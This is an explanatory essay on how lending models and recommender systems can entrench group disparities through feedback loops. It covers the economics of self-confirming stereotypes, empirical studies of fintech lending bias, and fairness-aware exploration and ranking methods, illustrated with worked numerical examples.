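Economists had described a similar loop in the job market long before lenders began retraining models. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked how employers' low opinion of one group could be accurate when both groups started with the same abilities. In their model, workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers then decide whom to promote. Employers can see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not who has trained, so they set a stricter standard for a group in which they expect fewer trained workers.

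A version with simple numbers shows how two opposite beliefs can both come true. Promotion is worth 10,000 euros to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly across workers from nothing to 10,000 euros. Trained workers pass the test 30 per cent of the time, untrained workers fail it 60 per cent of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer gains as much by promoting a trained worker as it loses by promoting an untrained one, so it promotes anyone who is more likely than not to be trained.

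If employers expect 60 per cent of a group to be trained, they promote workers with unclear results, because 72 per cent of those workers are trained. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 40 to 100 per cent. That increase is worth 6,000 euros, so the 60 per cent of workers whose training costs less than this train, as employers expected. If employers expect only 30 per cent to be trained, they reject workers with unclear results, and training raises the chance of promotion from zero to 30 per cent. That increase is worth 3,000 euros, so 30 per cent of workers train, again as employers expected.

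In general, a belief that a share π of the group is trained confirms itself if

π = G(β(s(π)))

Here s(π) is the standard employers set given this belief, β is what training is worth to a worker who faces that standard, and G is the share of workers whose training costs no more than β. Discrimination can persist when the equation has more than one solution. Everyone would be better off at the highest solution, but no employer can reach it alone, because workers choose whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. The same reasoning could apply to credit. Someone who expects lenders to refuse her whatever she does has less reason to build up savings or a good payment record.

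Coate and Loury then asked whether a temporary rule requiring equal promotion rates would break the loop. It can if employers apply the lenient standard to both groups, because 60 per cent of each group then trains and the rule is no longer necessary. But the rule can also lead to what they call a patronising equilibrium. In the example, employers could promote everyone in the disadvantaged group who passes or gets an unclear result, along with a third of those who fail. An untrained worker then has a 60 per cent chance of promotion and a trained worker is certain of it, so training is worth 4,000 euros and only 40 per cent train. Employers promote 76 per cent of both groups, as the rule requires, and still correctly believe that the groups differ. With these numbers, this outcome can last if the majority makes up about 70 per cent of workers or more.

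Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt the gloomier prediction. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the good outcome with participants, but not the patronising one. People invested more than the theory predicts, which the researchers attributed to a preference for certainty.

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2020) later extended the idea to models that an institution keeps retraining on people's responses. Microsoft Research explains the main result using the example of a university that admits students by test score. If the same score means different things in two groups, no single threshold suits both. A threshold that is too strict for one group discourages its members from studying, and the next round of data seems to justify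 an even stricter one.

Giving each group its own rule can fail to solve the problem when even the best rule makes some mistakes. A group that starts with few qualified members then faces a rule fitted to that low starting point, which again discourages its members from investing in qualifications. Subsidising the cost of becoming qualified raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate in every version of the model. Coate and Loury had similarly argued that rewarding workers directly for their progress would be more reliable than forcing employers to promote them.

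### Applicants who stop applying

Some people don't apply for credit because they expect to be refused. *Know Thyself* (Kumar, 2021) reports that these discouraged borrowers made up about 15 per cent of American households in surveys from 1998 to 2007, and 13 per cent in a different survey covering 2013 to 2020. Many of them might be creditworthy. Their absence can make a lender's statistics look fairer. For example, a lender might approve 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. If 30 of the refused people in the second group stop applying, and the lender makes the same decisions about everyone else, it approves 40 of the remaining 70, or 57 per cent. The approval gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to three, although no one else has received a loan.

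This is a form of survivorship bias. It appeared in a simulation that Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues describe in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*. Each simulated applicant could see whether a bank approved ten acquaintances, eight of them from the applicant's own group. Applicants gave up if the bank wrongly refused them twice in a row, or if it refused them once and they saw their own group refused more often than the other. Applicants also left if the bank correctly identified them as likely to default.

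With no fairness rule, the shares of the two groups still applying differed by 26.6 percentage points by the second round. The bank's decisions nevertheless looked fairer over the five rounds than in a version where nobody could leave. Requiring equal approval rates made the participation gap smaller but reversed it, as the advantaged group left faster. On the researchers' measure of long-term unfairness, where zero is perfectly fair, this rule scored 0.61 by the fifth round, compared with 0.24 for no rule.

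Applicants in this simulation give up very quickly. Only 15 per cent were still applying in the fifth round under the bank's ordinary policy, and between 18 and 24 per cent under the fairness rules. The simulation illustrates how approval statistics can mislead, but its dropout rates are not estimates of how many people real lenders drive away. A lender could check for the problem by counting how many refused applicants apply again and comparing the figure between groups.

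### When a fairer policy later costs the lender less

Lenders usually measure the cost of a fairness rule on past data, where approving people below the break-even point reduces profit by definition. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, examined what happens when the same applicants return after the first decisions have changed their scores. They gave the lender a fairness weight ranging from 0, where it considers only its own losses, to 1, where it considers only fairness. They then looked for cases in which a higher weight later left both the lender and fairness no worse off, and at least one of them better off.

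The argument rests on applicants at the lender's break-even point. In the earlier example, where the lender earns 100 euros if a loan is repaid and loses 400 if it isn't, a loan to an applicant with an 80 per cent chance of repaying has an expected profit of zero. If she repays, her chance of repaying the next loan might rise to 85 per cent, and a second loan would then earn an expected 25 euros. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Approving her is therefore worth 0.8 × 25 = 20 euros in the second round, while refusing her is worth nothing. For applicants just below the break-even point, the expected loss on the first loan is tiny and the later gain is almost the same.

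Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when this kind of gain exists, giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice in the second round. Some policy that gives it more weight does at least as well for both sides. The proof applies to what they call Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, which is meant to improve the worse-off group's position and never lowers either group's approval rate.

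Egalitarian fairness aims to close the gap between the groups, and a lender can do this partly by refusing more people from the advantaged group. The lender then gives up the later gains from those people. The result therefore holds only if the lender gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged group, and if the disadvantaged group does not overtake the advantaged one.

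The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants using the American credit data that Liu's team used. They again added 75 points for repayment and removed 150 for default, but also took 50 points from anyone the lender refused. With the Rawlsian version, every fairness weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice for the second round. At that weight, the lender's minimum score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the minimum for White applicants stayed the same. When repayment added 150 points instead of 75, the weight rose to 0.27 and the minimum score for Black applicants fell to 550. With the egalitarian version, the lender did best by ignoring fairness, because White applicants made up 88 per cent of the population and refusing more of them cost it too much.

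The comparison covers only the second round, so it leaves out what the lender loses in the first round by approving people below its break-even point. Those losses are negligible for a very small change in the threshold, but may not be for a drop of 75 points. A real lender would have to add up both rounds, and it would keep the later gain only if the borrowers came back to it instead of going to a competitor.

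A lender that judges itself by the accuracy of its decisions can also appear to gain when its borrowers are worse off, because default makes them easier to classify. Such a lender counts each refusal of someone who would have repaid as a mistake. If it refuses a group of people who each have a 50 per cent chance of repaying, half of those refusals are mistakes. Suppose it lends to them instead, half default, and the defaults cut those borrowers' chance of repaying another loan to 20 per cent. If it now refuses the defaulters, only 20 per cent of those refusals are mistakes.

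Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the fairness weight increased, the lender approved more Black applicants who were more likely to default than to repay, and the group's average chance of repaying fell. The lender's accuracy improved at first, but judged by profits and losses on the loans it made, it never did better than with a weight of zero.

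## Whether automated lending has widened gaps between groups

The simulations by Liu's and Valdrighi's teams used real credit scores, but the researchers chose how much each loan would change them. To find out whether automated lending has widened gaps in practice, researchers need records of real loans that show which group each applicant belongs to. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the records often leave out the applicant's group. American lenders have to record the race and gender of mortgage applicants, as Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) explain in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, but another rule generally forbids them to ask about either when people apply for other loans. Studies of those loans usually have to estimate race from names and addresses.

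Studies have found both wider and narrower gaps between groups under automated lending, partly because they compare it with different things. Some compare software with human loan officers, and others compare a new algorithm with an older one.

### Sharper predictions and wider price gaps

The best-known evidence of widening comes from *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), in which Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues predicted defaults on American mortgages, first with traditional statistical models and then with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In the researchers' simulation of a credit market where interest rates depend on predicted risk, machine learning widened the differences in rates both between groups and within them.

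A better model makes more varied predictions because it can distinguish between borrowers whom a cruder model treats alike. Suppose an old model gives every borrower in two groups of 100 a 10 per cent chance of default. A new model gives half of the 200 borrowers a 5 per cent chance and the other half 15 per cent. If 60 of the safer borrowers belong to group A and 40 to group B, average predicted risk falls to 9 per cent in group A and rises to 11 per cent in group B, a gap of two percentage points. Within each group, the safer and riskier borrowers are now ten points apart. The 40 safer borrowers in group B still gain from the new model because their predicted risk falls from 10 to 5 per cent.

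A flexible model can widen gaps between groups in two ways. It may detect, for example, that large debts are especially risky for people with unsteady incomes, a combination that is more common in one group. It may also infer people's race from other facts, such as where they live and what kind of loan they want, and use race itself to predict risk. Fuster and colleagues call this triangulation. A borrower with a good record could then pay more because of how other members of her group had repaid.

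One way to separate the effects of triangulation (inferring race from other borrower data) and flexibility is to include each borrower's race in a simple model. The simple model then already has the information triangulation could supply, so any further change from switching to a flexible model comes from flexibility. Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider gaps mainly to flexibility.

This study used real data on defaults, but its interest rates came from a simulated market. It therefore estimates what would happen if lenders switched to machine learning, not what they charged after switching.

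### When software replaces loan officers

Automation can narrow gaps when the alternative is a person who treats applicants unequally. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which American lenders made more than $800 billion of loans to small businesses during the pandemic. The government guaranteed every loan in full and set its size as a fixed share of the firm's payroll. Lenders didn't need to predict who would repay, but they had far more applications than they could process, so they had to decide whom to serve first.

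The researchers estimated the race of the business owners for 4.2 million loans. Fintech lenders, which are technology companies with highly automated systems, made 17.4 per cent of the loans but 53.6 per cent of those to Black-owned businesses. Black-owned businesses received 26.5 per cent of fintech loans, 6.2 per cent of loans from the four largest banks and 3.3 per cent of loans from small banks.

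These figures could reflect where people chose to apply, so Howell and colleagues looked at small banks that automated their loan processing during the programme. The share of their loans that went to Black-owned businesses had been 4.4 per cent, and it rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that didn't automate. This was partly because automation made small loans worth processing, and a disproportionate number of those went to Black-owned businesses. The effect was still 4.3 points after the researchers allowed for loan size, location and other traits of the firms.

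The researchers also had data on about 280,000 applications to Lendio, an online marketplace that sent each to a bank or a fintech lender more or less at random. Black-owned businesses were as likely as others to get a loan from the fintech lenders. At conventional lenders, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan from that lender, and 5.8 points more likely to get no loan at all. Automation also made more difference in areas with more anti-Black prejudice, as measured by Google searches and bias tests, among other things. This suggests that automation worked partly by taking decisions away from biased staff.

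However, the software in this study checked payrolls and paperwork and did not score risk. The results show that human lenders can be worse than an automated process, but they do not show how a credit model would treat the same businesses if the lender stood to lose money.

The evidence from mortgages is more mixed. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared the interest rates of borrowers who posed the same risk. It covered mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, and mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly higher rates on both, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. On Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mortgages, the gap was about as large at fintech lenders as at other lenders. Fintech lenders had smaller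 gaps only on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* reports that an earlier version of this research found a clearer benefit in approvals, with a gap of about 6 per cent among face-to-face lenders and none among algorithmic lenders. Discrimination also declined between 2009 and 2015. This is one of the few findings about change over time, and it goes against the idea that gaps kept widening as lending moved online. But the housing market was recovering from a crash in those years, and the decline covers many lenders, so it can't show what happened inside any one lender's model.

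Biased loan officers may also explain only a small part of the approval gap. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses confidential data on mortgage applications, including the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which do not use race. These systems approved minority applicants less often. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they had, and such differences explained most of the gap in lenders' refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, at least some of which was explained by risk factors missing from the data. If loan officers' bias contributes so little to the gap, replacing them with software can't close much of it.

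### Prices that don't match the risk

The interest rates two groups pay don't by themselves show whether a lender has priced risk correctly, because the groups may differ in risk. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, tested whether prices matched risk at a large American fintech platform. The platform gave them data on 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including all the information its model had used to assess the borrowers. Software had made every approval and pricing decision.

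Researchers have used a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed to compare how lenders treat different groups. If a lender judges risk correctly, riskier borrowers pay higher rates but also default more, so each group's loans should earn about the same return after losses. If one group's loans earn more than the others', that group is paying too much for its risk. Comparing default rates is less reliable, because they can differ between groups even when the lender applies the same standard to both. For example, a lender that accepts everyone with less than a 10 per cent chance of default may have borrowers whose average risk is 4 per cent in one group and 7 per cent in another.

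The table shows the yearly return on loans to each group. The last two columns show the researchers' estimates of how approvals and interest rates would change if the model also used race and gender.

| Borrowers | Yearly return | Change in approval rate | Change in interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | +1 point | Little change |
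| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 points | Little change |

Black borrowers and men therefore got relatively cheap loans for the risk they posed, and women got relatively expensive ones. The platform's caution can't explain this, because it aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. Black borrowers and men were among the groups with the highest targets, so their loans should have earned slightly more than others, not less. Coots and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, so the gap probably doesn't come from these borrowers shopping around more and accepting only good offers.

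The most likely explanation is that the model misjudged risk. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers built a substitute model from the same data, again without race or gender. The substitute considerably underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's actual interest rates suggest that its own model made the same errors, because among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

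These errors are skewed in the same direction across a whole group, unlike the noise in credit files that Blattner and Nelson measured. They also differ from the errors of a lender that overestimates a group's risk, refuses to lend to it, and so never finds out it was wrong, because this platform lent to Black borrowers and could see their defaults.

A model that ignores group membership may be unable to correct errors in its predictions for each group. Suppose 100 borrowers have identical records. Eighty belong to group A, where 10 per cent default, and 20 to group B, where 15 per cent do. The model's best prediction for all 100 is 11 per cent, which is one point too high for group A and four points too low for group B. If the next 100 borrowers have the same mix and default rates, retraining won't change the prediction. This would happen even if the lender saw every outcome and its decisions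 affected nobody's behaviour, so an error that survives retraining doesn't prove there is a feedback loop.

To correct for the difference between groups, the model would need data on each borrower's group, or on whatever accounts for the difference. Coots and colleagues suggest that this might be something like having relatives who can help in an emergency, but they don't know, and a lender might find such information hard to collect.

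In their data, adding race and gender to the model brought its predictions into line with actual defaults for every group but hardly improved overall accuracy. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. A lender that tracked only the AUC could easily miss the errors for particular groups.

American law forbids lenders to use race or gender in this way, so a lender with these data can't easily both ignore group membership and charge equally risky people the same. Removing the gap in prediction error would also lower Black applicants' approval rate by three percentage points and raise that of other racial groups by one. Black applicants who still got loans would pay more.

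The study covers a single lender, and its test works only for prices. A lender that refused Black applicants at random but charged the rest fairly would pass. The study also relies on estimates of race and gender, which may make the gaps look smaller than they are. But Coots and colleagues cite other research with similar results, including findings that credit scores underestimate risk for Black borrowers and, among subprime borrowers, overestimate it for women.

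### Why the studies disagree

Howell's and Fuster's findings could both hold for the same lender. Suppose its approval gap is 20 percentage points when loan officers decide, falls to 12 when a simple scorecard replaces them, and rises to 15 when machine learning replaces the scorecard. Machine learning would then have narrowed the gap by five points relative to the loan officers but widened it by three relative to the scorecard.

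The studies also differ in what they count as a gap. In Fuster's simulated market, the gap widens whenever the groups' average interest rates move apart, even if the new rates reflect real risk. Bartlett and Coots both ask whether people pay more than their risk justifies, but they reach opposite results for Black borrowers, perhaps partly because they studied different loans. Bartlett studied mortgages guaranteed by someone other than the lender. Equally risky borrowers may pay different prices for these loans because of how much competition the lender faces or how readily they accept its first offer. On the fintech platform Coots studied, the lender set prices using its estimate of risk, so errors in that estimate could make loans too cheap as well as too expensive.

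The same approval figures can show a group gaining more in relative terms while the gap in percentage points widens. Upstart, an American company whose lending model also considers unconventional data such as education, compared its decisions in 2023 with those of a more traditional model. It reported that its own model approved 101 per cent more applicants overall and 116 per cent more Black applicants. If, for example, the traditional model had approved 20 per cent of all applicants and 10 per cent of Black applicants, Upstart's would have approved about 40 per cent and 22 per cent, and the gap would have grown from 10 percentage points to almost 19. Interest rates in Upstart's comparison were 38 per cent lower overall and 34 per cent lower for Black applicants, so Black applicants received a slightly smaller reduction than average.

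Results from other countries may not be comparable with the American ones, because lenders there use different data and researchers study different groups. *Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 100,000 small loans from an online platform in Spain, using data that included bank transactions and details of the device used to apply. The researchers looked at gender, age, marital status, number of children and single parenthood rather than race. They found that a model could look fair for each trait on its own and still be unfair to people with particular combinations of traits.

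For example, a lender might approve 75 per cent of fathers and childless women but only 45 per cent of mothers and childless men. If the four groups are the same size, it approves 60 per cent of men, women, parents and childless people alike. A check on gender alone or parenthood alone would find no gap, although the approval rate for mothers is 30 percentage points lower than for fathers. Most of the American studies compare broad racial groups or men with women, so they could miss gaps of this kind.

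### One model over several versions

None of these studies follows a credit model through successive rounds of retraining to see whether gaps between groups grow. Fuster compared two types of model on the same data. Coots used returns on loans from a single year. The lenders in Howell's study were not predicting repayment, so they had no risk model to retrain. These studies measure disparities at a particular time, and a disparity can exist without a feedback loop.

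The closest thing to a record of one model over time comes from the law firm Relman Colfax (2024). It monitored Upstart's lending model under an agreement between the company and two campaigning organisations, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. In November 2021, Relman Colfax reported that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than non-Hispanic White applicants. In September 2022, it again found significant disparities in a more recent version and identified an alternative model that would probably have reduced them while predicting about as well. But Upstart updated its model before Relman Colfax finished the analysis, so the firm recommended applying its methods to the current model and future updates instead of adopting that alternative.

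The approval gap appeared in at least two versions of the model. But the 2021 comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness, so a lasting difference in applicants' incomes or debts could have produced the gap even if retraining had no effect. In its final report, the monitor found some price differences for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but none large enough to call for further review. It also found no quantitative evidence that any of the model's inputs were close stand-ins for race or other protected traits.

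Upstart reported a larger advantage over traditional lending in 2023 than in 2019. In the 2019 results, which the Chicago Fed describes, its model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 16 per cent lower on average. By 2023, Upstart was reporting 101 per cent more approvals and rates 38 per cent lower. These figures don't suggest that the model was gradually shutting people out, but they don't isolate the effect of retraining, because the applicants, the economy and the traditional model used for comparison may all have changed in the meantime.

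Studies that adjust for risk can also miss the effects of a feedback loop. Suppose two people start with the same finances and a credit score of 700. One gets a cheap loan, repays it and rises to 720. The other is offered only an expensive loan, falls behind and drops to 640. If a second lender now accepts the first person and refuses the second, a study that compares people with equal scores will find that this lender treated everybody alike. That may be fair to the second lender, but the adjustment leaves out the damage the first lender did. The small unexplained gap that Bhutta and colleagues found could therefore occur with no feedback loop, or with a strong one that works through credit scores, which Duarte and Fonseca showed can partly cause the defaults they predict.

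A lender that kept its old models could learn more about why an approval gap grew by running them all on the same applicants. Suppose the gap was 20 percentage points in 2022 and 24 in 2024. If the 2024 model produces a gap of 20 points on the 2022 applicants, the growth came from a change in who applied. If it produces 24, the growth came from a change in the model, but perhaps only because engineers added new inputs or a recession hit one group harder.

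The lender could isolate the effect of learning only from accepted borrowers by training two more models on data from the same period, one using its ordinary accepted borrowers and the other using applicants it had approved at random. If the first model produced a larger gap on the same applicants, missing outcomes for refused applicants would be a likely cause. This test would not measure the harm that earlier refusals and high interest rates had already done to people's finances. Outside researchers can rarely attempt it because they would need every old version of the model, and even the platform that gave Coots and colleagues access to its records did not share its risk scores.

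## Technical ways to weaken the loops and what they cost

A lender that approves some applicants at random can measure how much its missing records have distorted its model and use those loans to help correct the distortion. Other remedies limit how much a recommender shifts opinions, or evaluate a lender by its borrowers' outcomes over many rounds of lending. Nearly all the evidence for these remedies comes from simulations, and most of them reduce the platform's clicks or the lender's profit.

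### Choosing a few cases at random

A little exploration can help a post recover from an unlucky start. Suppose a post has a true click rate of 12 per cent but got only 8 clicks in its first 100 showings, so the platform now shows only a rival post with a true rate of 10 per cent. If the platform reserves 5 per cent of the next 10,000 showings for the first post, that post gets 500 showings and about 60 clicks. Its recorded rate rises to 68 in 600, or 11.3 per cent, and it overtakes its rival.

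Exploration loses more clicks when most of the neglected posts really are worse. If the platform's top-ranked posts get clicks 10 per cent of the time and random posts 4 per cent, giving random posts 5 per cent of all showings reduces total clicks by 3 per cent. Each neglected post may also get few of those showings. If 1,000 of them share 500 showings, each gets only half a showing on average, so the model has to learn about each post from reactions to similar ones.

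Even with some random choices, the records contain far more of the favoured cases. Engineers can correct for this by recording the probability of each choice and giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to be chosen, a method called inverse probability weighting. Suppose a lender approves all of 100 strong applicants and a random ten of 100 weak ones. If 90 strong borrowers and six weak ones repay, the repayment rate in the raw records is 96 in 110, or 87 per cent. Each weak borrower had a one-in-ten chance of approval, so each counts as ten applicants. The six repayments then count as 60, and the rate becomes 150 in 200, or 75 per cent, which is a much better estimate for all applicants.

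This correction becomes unreliable when the probabilities are very small. If the lender approved only 1 per cent of weak applicants, each one approved would count as 100 applicants, so a single default could greatly change the estimate. If the probability is zero, as it was for LendingClub applicants below the minimum credit score, there are no borrowers to reweight.

### Exploration in lending

In 2020 Kilbertus and colleagues showed that a lender who sees only the outcomes of approved loans must make some decisions at random to avoid making bias worse. They assumed that the pool of applicants stays the same. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the idea to applicants whose credit scores change after each loan.

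They first show that a lender can't check its fairness using accepted applicants alone. All of these applicants were approved, so the approval rate is 100 per cent in every group and the measured gap in equal opportunity is always zero, however many good borrowers the lender has refused.

The lender can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but errors in these predictions matter more for a group with more refusals. Suppose a model underestimates the repayment rate of refused applicants by ten percentage points in each of two groups. If the lender refuses 20 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other, its estimate of the overall repayment rate is two points too low for the first group and six points too low for the second, which creates a false gap of four points between them.

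Valdrighi and colleagues' method, SELLF, trains a repayment model and a lending policy together. The policy gives each applicant a probability of approval instead of a yes or no. Training penalises the policy for gaps between groups, and for separating accepted and refused applicants so sharply that reweighting becomes unreliable. SELLF keeps the weights from becoming too large by basing them on the chance that at least one policy so far would have accepted the applicant. Someone with a 5 per cent chance under each of ten successive policies has a 40 per cent chance overall.

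The researchers tested SELLF on simulated applicants with credit scores from 1 to 10. Repayment raises the score by one and default lowers it by one. The lender breaks even at an 80 per cent chance of repayment. The table shows the gap in approval rates among people who would repay, and the lender's reward, which includes the 1,000 units it started with.

| Lending policy | Approval gap | Reward |
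|---|---|---|
| Seeks only profit | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Fairness method that sees every applicant's outcome | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |
| SELLF, but refusing anyone with an approval probability below 25 per cent | 5 points | 1,326 |

Three existing methods that measured fairness only among accepted applicants left gaps of 30 to 41 points. SELLF almost eliminated the gap, but the lender's gain on its initial 1,000 units fell by about 60 per cent, from 625 to 246. Much of this cost seems to come from the fairness requirement rather than from exploration, because the method that had access to every outcome, and so didn't need to explore, earned even less.

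More exploration isn't always better. Other runs measured fairness by the accuracy of decisions in each group. In those runs, the strongest penalty for separating accepted and refused applicants led the lender to approve too many people and produced the largest gap between groups.

These experiments can also harm borrowers. Suppose a lender refuses 5,000 applicants of a certain type each year because it thinks they have only a 60 per cent chance of repaying. It now approves 100 of them at random, earning 300 euros on each repaid loan and losing 700 on each default. If 80 per cent of such applicants would in fact repay, the lender earns about 10,000 euros from the experiment and learns that it could earn about 500,000 euros a year by approving all 5,000. If the 60 per cent estimate was right, the lender loses about 10,000 euros and 40 people default, which stays on their credit files even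 if the lender stops the experiment.

This happened on a larger scale with Monedo's random loans in Spain, where about 1,300 borrowers fell behind on repayments. In the SELLF simulation, too, an experimental loan lowers an applicant's score if they default, while a refusal leaves it unchanged. Such loans can harm borrowers much more than an irrelevant video harms a viewer.

The version of SELLF in the last row of the table reduces this risk by never lending to applicants with a low probability of approval. It earned more than the full version and still kept the gap at five points, but the lender gets no direct evidence about the people it always refuses. A lender could also keep experimental loans small. A subsidy like the one that ends the subprime trap would cover the lender's losses, but it wouldn't repair the borrowers' credit records.

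### More variety in political feeds

Random content can also limit a feed's influence on opinion, but inefficiently. In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, opinions range from 0 to 1, and the feed normally shows each user the nearer extreme. If the platform replaces a fifth of the content with posts from random points on the scale, a user whose opinion is nearer 1 sees posts that average 0.9, and her opinion settles around 0.9 instead of 1. Her engagement, measured as her opinion multiplied by the post's position, falls by about 19 per cent.

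De Pasquale and colleagues recommend setting a minimum exposure for each viewpoint instead. A post's exposure is the chance that the user will notice it at its place in the list. The platform meets the minimum with the opposing posts that interest the user most. Suppose a user clicks on 8 per cent of posts from her own side and 2 per cent of opposing posts, but has a 6 per cent chance of clicking on an opposing post about her home town. Replacing one of her own side's posts with a random opposing post lowers the chance of a click by six percentage points, while replacing it with the post about her home town lowers it by two.

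Changing each person's feed separately may have little effect if people mostly talk to others who agree with them. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore suggest that recommenders account for how users influence one another.

### When a penalty for harm changes nothing

A platform might try to limit harm by adding a penalty to its ranking formula. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) proved that this can have no effect if the formula treats people's tastes as fixed.

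In their model, the recommender never suggests harmful content, but users who reject its suggestions may find some elsewhere. Let p be the chance that a user accepts a suggestion, h the chance that whatever she finds on her own is harmful, and λ the weight the platform gives to preventing harm. The platform maximises

p − λ(1 − p)h = (1 + λh)p − λh

If h is fixed, this is highest when p is highest, whatever the value of λ. A platform could therefore announce a large penalty for harm and still recommend whatever gets the most clicks.

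The result changes if recommendations also affect h. Suppose users accept 80 per cent of one feed's suggestions, but the feed gives them a taste for similar material, so that h, the harmful share of what they find elsewhere, is 30 per cent. They then choose harmful content 6 per cent of the time. If users accept 75 per cent of a milder feed's suggestions and h stays at 10 per cent, they choose harmful content 2.5 per cent of the time.

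Chee and colleagues tested recommenders that allow for changing tastes. They used real film ratings, and relied on parental guidelines to decide which films counted as harmful. The recommenders scored up to 77 per cent better than the alternatives on a combined measure of clicks and harm. But the researchers assumed that people's tastes move towards the films they choose, so the test doesn't show how much a platform could reduce harm in practice.

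### Recommenders designed as controllers

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and adjusts the heating accordingly. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, designed a recommender that treats political opinion in a similar way. It minimises

cost = −expected clicks + γ × polarisation

Opinions range from −1 to +1. Those between −0.5 and +0.5 add nothing to polarisation, and those outside that range add the square of their distance from it, so +0.7 adds 0.04 and +0.9 adds 0.16. A higher γ puts more weight on reducing polarisation.

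The recommender has no direct measure of people's opinions, so it estimates them from clicks. It keeps each user's recommendations the same for 60 steps while opinions settle, and a neural network then infers the opinions from the click rates. Another part of the system estimates how changing one user's recommendations affects her opinion and those of the people she influences. The recommender then slightly adjusts everyone's recommendations to reduce the quantity it is designed to minimise, and the cycle repeats.

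In simulations with 15 users, this system had about 9.3 per cent less polarisation and 1.3 per cent more clicks than a version that ignored the users' influence on one another. Giving more weight to reducing polarisation reduced clicks only slightly, partly because seven of the 15 users liked content close to their own opinions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expect clicks to fall further if everyone prefers extreme content.

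The method would be hard to use on a large platform. A complete table of who influences whom has 225 entries for 15 users, but a trillion for a million users. To train and test the neural network, the researchers also showed the simulated users random political positions for 100 steps, then asked for their opinions, and repeated this 500 times. A real platform would have to run similar experiments on its users' opinions before it could use the method.

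The formula also involves a political choice about which opinions count as extreme. The recommender then pushes people towards the accepted range, even if they reached their views by careful thought. Penalising induced preference shifts, as Carroll and colleagues proposed, involves a similar choice about which shifts to allow.

### Ranking by the values users choose

Platforms could instead let users decide what their feeds should promote. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system in which a language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values. Users give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for power gets a total of 3.

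To test whether people could recognise the result, the researchers showed each participant two unlabelled versions of their own X feed, one ranked by X and one by values. In the first experiment, with 141 people, the values-ranked feed promoted a single value that mattered to the participant. Participants identified it 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time, and those who changed several recognised it 62 per cent of the time. People can therefore control their feeds in this way, but the effect is harder to see when they combine several values.

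The chosen weights tended to match people's own values, so this kind of ranking may mainly show them what they already agree with. Milli and colleagues found a similar risk when they ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. One possible safeguard is to limit how far users can raise or lower the weight of a value, so that nobody can completely suppress a competing value. Another is a bridging algorithm, which looks for posts that express competing values but appeal to people on different sides. Both safeguards give users less of what they asked for.

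Each participant used the system in a single session, and the researchers didn't measure whether it changed their opinions. In Piccardi's re-ranking experiment, people's feelings about the other party did change, but the researchers chose which posts to move. The value-based system re-ranked only posts that X had already selected. If users clicked more on the posts it promoted, X's algorithm might learn to supply more like them, which would create another feedback loop.

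### Fair decisions that lead to unequal wealth

A lender can treat two groups equally in every round and still widen the gap between them. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 400 people who would repay apply from one group but only 100 from the other. The lender approves 80 per cent of these applicants in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity. If each repaid loan makes the borrower 1,000 euros richer, average wealth rises by 320 euros in the first group and 80 in the second. The wealth gap grows by 240 euros per person, and if wealthier groups apply more often, it grows faster in the next round.

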